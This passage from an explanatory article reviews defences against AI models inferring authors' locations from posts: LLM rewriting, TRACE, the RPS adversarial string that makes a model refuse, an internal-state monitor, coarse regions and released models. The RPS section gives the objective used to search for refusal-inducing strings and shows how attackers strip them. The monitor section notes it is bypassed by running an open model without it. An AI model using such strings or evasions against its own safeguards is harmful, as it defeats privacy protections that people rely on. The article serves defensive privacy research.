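Rewriting hid almost every city but left the country recognisable nearly half the time. A country can be harder to hide because clues to it can run through the whole text, whereas clues to a city are often specific enough to cut. Hiding the city may be enough for someone avoiding a stalker in their own country, but not for an exile who needs to keep their country secret. Staab and colleagues report that GPT-4 could still infer about 45% of all locations after three rounds of rewriting. That figure fits the table only if naming the right country counted as correct even when the label was a city.

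The attacker used the same prompt as in Staab and colleagues' 2023 study, so it wasn't told that the text had been rewritten. GPT-4 may also have overestimated the safety of its own rewrites. After five rounds, the text appeared about 4 percentage points safer when GPT-4 evaluated it than when Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 did. The method offers no guarantee against a stronger model or someone who already knows something about the author. Staab and colleagues didn't address changes to writing style or report separate results for any language other than English.

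Each round cost less than $0.035 per comment with GPT-4, but users have to send OpenAI the text they want to protect. Llama 3.1, which people with suitable hardware can run themselves, did almost as well.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) built on this method. Its version, TRACE, also measures which words a language model attends to most just before it guesses, and passes them to the rewriter with a step-by-step account of how the model reached its guess. On synthetic comments, Llama 2 located 53 of 72 authors (73.6%) from the original text and 5 (6.9%) after TRACE. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably locate more.

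Across all attributes, TRACE's advantage over the 2024 method depended on which model rewrote the text. With GPT-4o as the attacker and GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, the attacker's accuracy was 28.4% after TRACE and 39.1% after the older method. When GPT-4o was also the rewriter, the older method did slightly better, lowering the attacker's accuracy to 25.7%, compared with 26.7% for TRACE.

A language model scored the rewritten texts on whether they kept their meaning, stayed readable and avoided invented details. TRACE scored 81% in one comparison and 87% in another, against 92% and 88% for the older method. There are no separate scores for texts rewritten to hide location. In one example, a James Bond fan describes himself as "a bloke in Montreal" imagining himself in Sean Connery's roles. TRACE changed him to "a person in a city" who likes "famous movies". The rewrite was meant to hide the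 author's gender, but it also removed the city and most of the comment's other specific details.

Yan and colleagues did not test TRACE against an attacker who knew about it. All the examples in their paper are in English, so it is unclear whether the method would remove dialect clues in Arabic or Serbian.

### Making the model refuse

Their second defence, RPS, leaves the post as it is and adds a string of text that makes a language model decline to answer. A program changes the string at random, a few tokens at a time, and keeps changes that raise

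J(s) = log p("I") + β · log p("apologize" or "cannot")

Here, s is the string. The first probability is that the model's answer begins with "I", and the second is that the next word is one of the two that signal a refusal. The weight β was 5. The search needs these probabilities from the model, so Yan and colleagues did not use it on closed models such as GPT-4o. In the location test, the string reduced Llama 2's accuracy to zero.

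They also tested RPS against attackers who suspected it. Some cut up to 64 characters off the end of the post, and others had GPT-4o remove anything odd before making a guess. The table shows accuracy across all attributes:

| | Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.7% | 57.1% |
| RPS | 1.7% | 0% |
| RPS, end of the post cut off | 27.4% | 0.8% |
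| RPS, post cleaned by GPT-4o | 23.6% | 33.9% |

An attacker who knows about the string can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy. A person reading the post can ignore the string, since the post still contains every clue to the location.

Companies that run language models can make them refuse more dependably. The method in *Sanitize Your Responses* uses a small classifier to monitor the model's internal vectors as it writes. If the answer starts to reveal personal attributes, the software interrupts the model and tells it to revise what it has written. In tests of four models on synthetic comments, this reduced correct guesses from 45% to 3% on average. Rewriting the comments with GPT-4 beforehand reduced them to 18%, while safety instructions and extra safety training had almost no effect.

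The method barely changed the models' scores on ordinary tasks. It is most useful against casual snooping through commercial chatbots, because an attacker can download an open model and run it without the monitor.

### Coarser answers, no answers and totals

Developers can limit what a location model reveals by making its regions larger. A minimum population for each region, like the one Carmen 2.0 applies to cities, is a better rule than a fixed size in kilometres, because a 10 km circle might contain a million people or just twelve. The population rule resembles k-anonymity, a standard for tables of personal data under which each record must look the same as at least k − 1 others.

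The minimum has to account for other details in the posts, such as the author's job or a rare dialect. The developer also has to remove the smaller regions from the model itself. If the software predicts a neighbourhood internally and displays only the province, anyone with a copy of the model can retrieve the neighbourhood.

A model can also abstain when it is unsure. Suppose it guesses the location of 1,000 posts and gets 500 right. With a confidence threshold, it might answer for only 300 posts and get 270 right. Wrong guesses fall from 500 to 30, so fewer people risk being mistaken for someone else. But the people who wrote the 270 correctly located posts are as exposed as before, and whoever reads the answers has more reason to trust them. To protect these people too, the model should abstain when the region it would name is too small.

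A model that withholds location predictions below a confidence threshold needs to be well calibrated. Lutsai and Lampert's model appears to be overconfident, so a developer would have to recalibrate it before relying on such a threshold.

Many projects need only totals, such as the number of posts about flooding in each province. Totals can be accurate even when most of the individual guesses are wrong. If a classifier flags a share q of accounts, finds a share t of the people from a region and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, the true share is

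π = (q − f) / (t − f)

In the earlier example of an agency screening a million accounts, t was 90%, f was 5%, and the classifier flagged 5.85% of the accounts. The formula gives the correct share, 1%, even though only 15% of the flags were correct. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in f. If the agency believed f was 4%, the formula would give 2.2%, more than double the true share. Error rates therefore have to be measured on posts like the ones in the project.

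Small or frequently updated totals can still expose people. Suppose a map shows 41 accounts in a district on Monday and 40 on Tuesday. If only one person deleted their account in between, anyone who knows about the deletion can work out that person's district. Developers can reduce this risk by hiding small counts, rounding the rest and updating less often. They should also delete the individual predictions after adding them up, because otherwise the list that the totals were meant to replace will still exist.

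### Releasing the data or the model

Lutsai and Lampert withheld their dataset of tweets, profiles and geotags for privacy reasons, but published the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They wrote that the model could predict the location of any Twitter user from public information, and described it as "essentially plug-and-play".

There is a good case for releasing the model but not the tweets. Publishing the tweets would have exposed the people who wrote them, including any who later deleted their posts. The model lets other researchers check the results and map disasters without paying for access to X's data. It is also imprecise without profile text, and a general-purpose language model can often do better at locating someone who has posted a lot.

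The argument against releasing the model is that it can locate new people, so withholding the tweets protects only those in the training data. Once people have downloaded the model, its developers cannot withdraw it or control who uses it. A stalker with one target can already use a language model, so the release mainly helps someone who wants to screen millions of accounts cheaply.

Publishing the model may also reveal something about its training data. Goswami and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if their dialect models had been trained on a given text. The attack scored 0.73 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lutsai and Lampert trained their model on far more text, in only three passes, so it may reveal less, but that would need testing.

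Withholding data also hinders research. Staab and colleagues published their code but kept their labelled Reddit comments private, and repeated their main tests on synthetic comments that anyone can use. Yan and colleagues then had to collect and label their own Reddit comments, so the two studies' results on real posts are not directly comparable.

Developers of a worldwide location model can more safely publish the code, the error rates for each language and a version trained only on large regions. They can share the detailed model on request with researchers who explain what they need it for. This would slow some legitimate work, including in emergencies, so disaster agencies should be able to get approval in advance.
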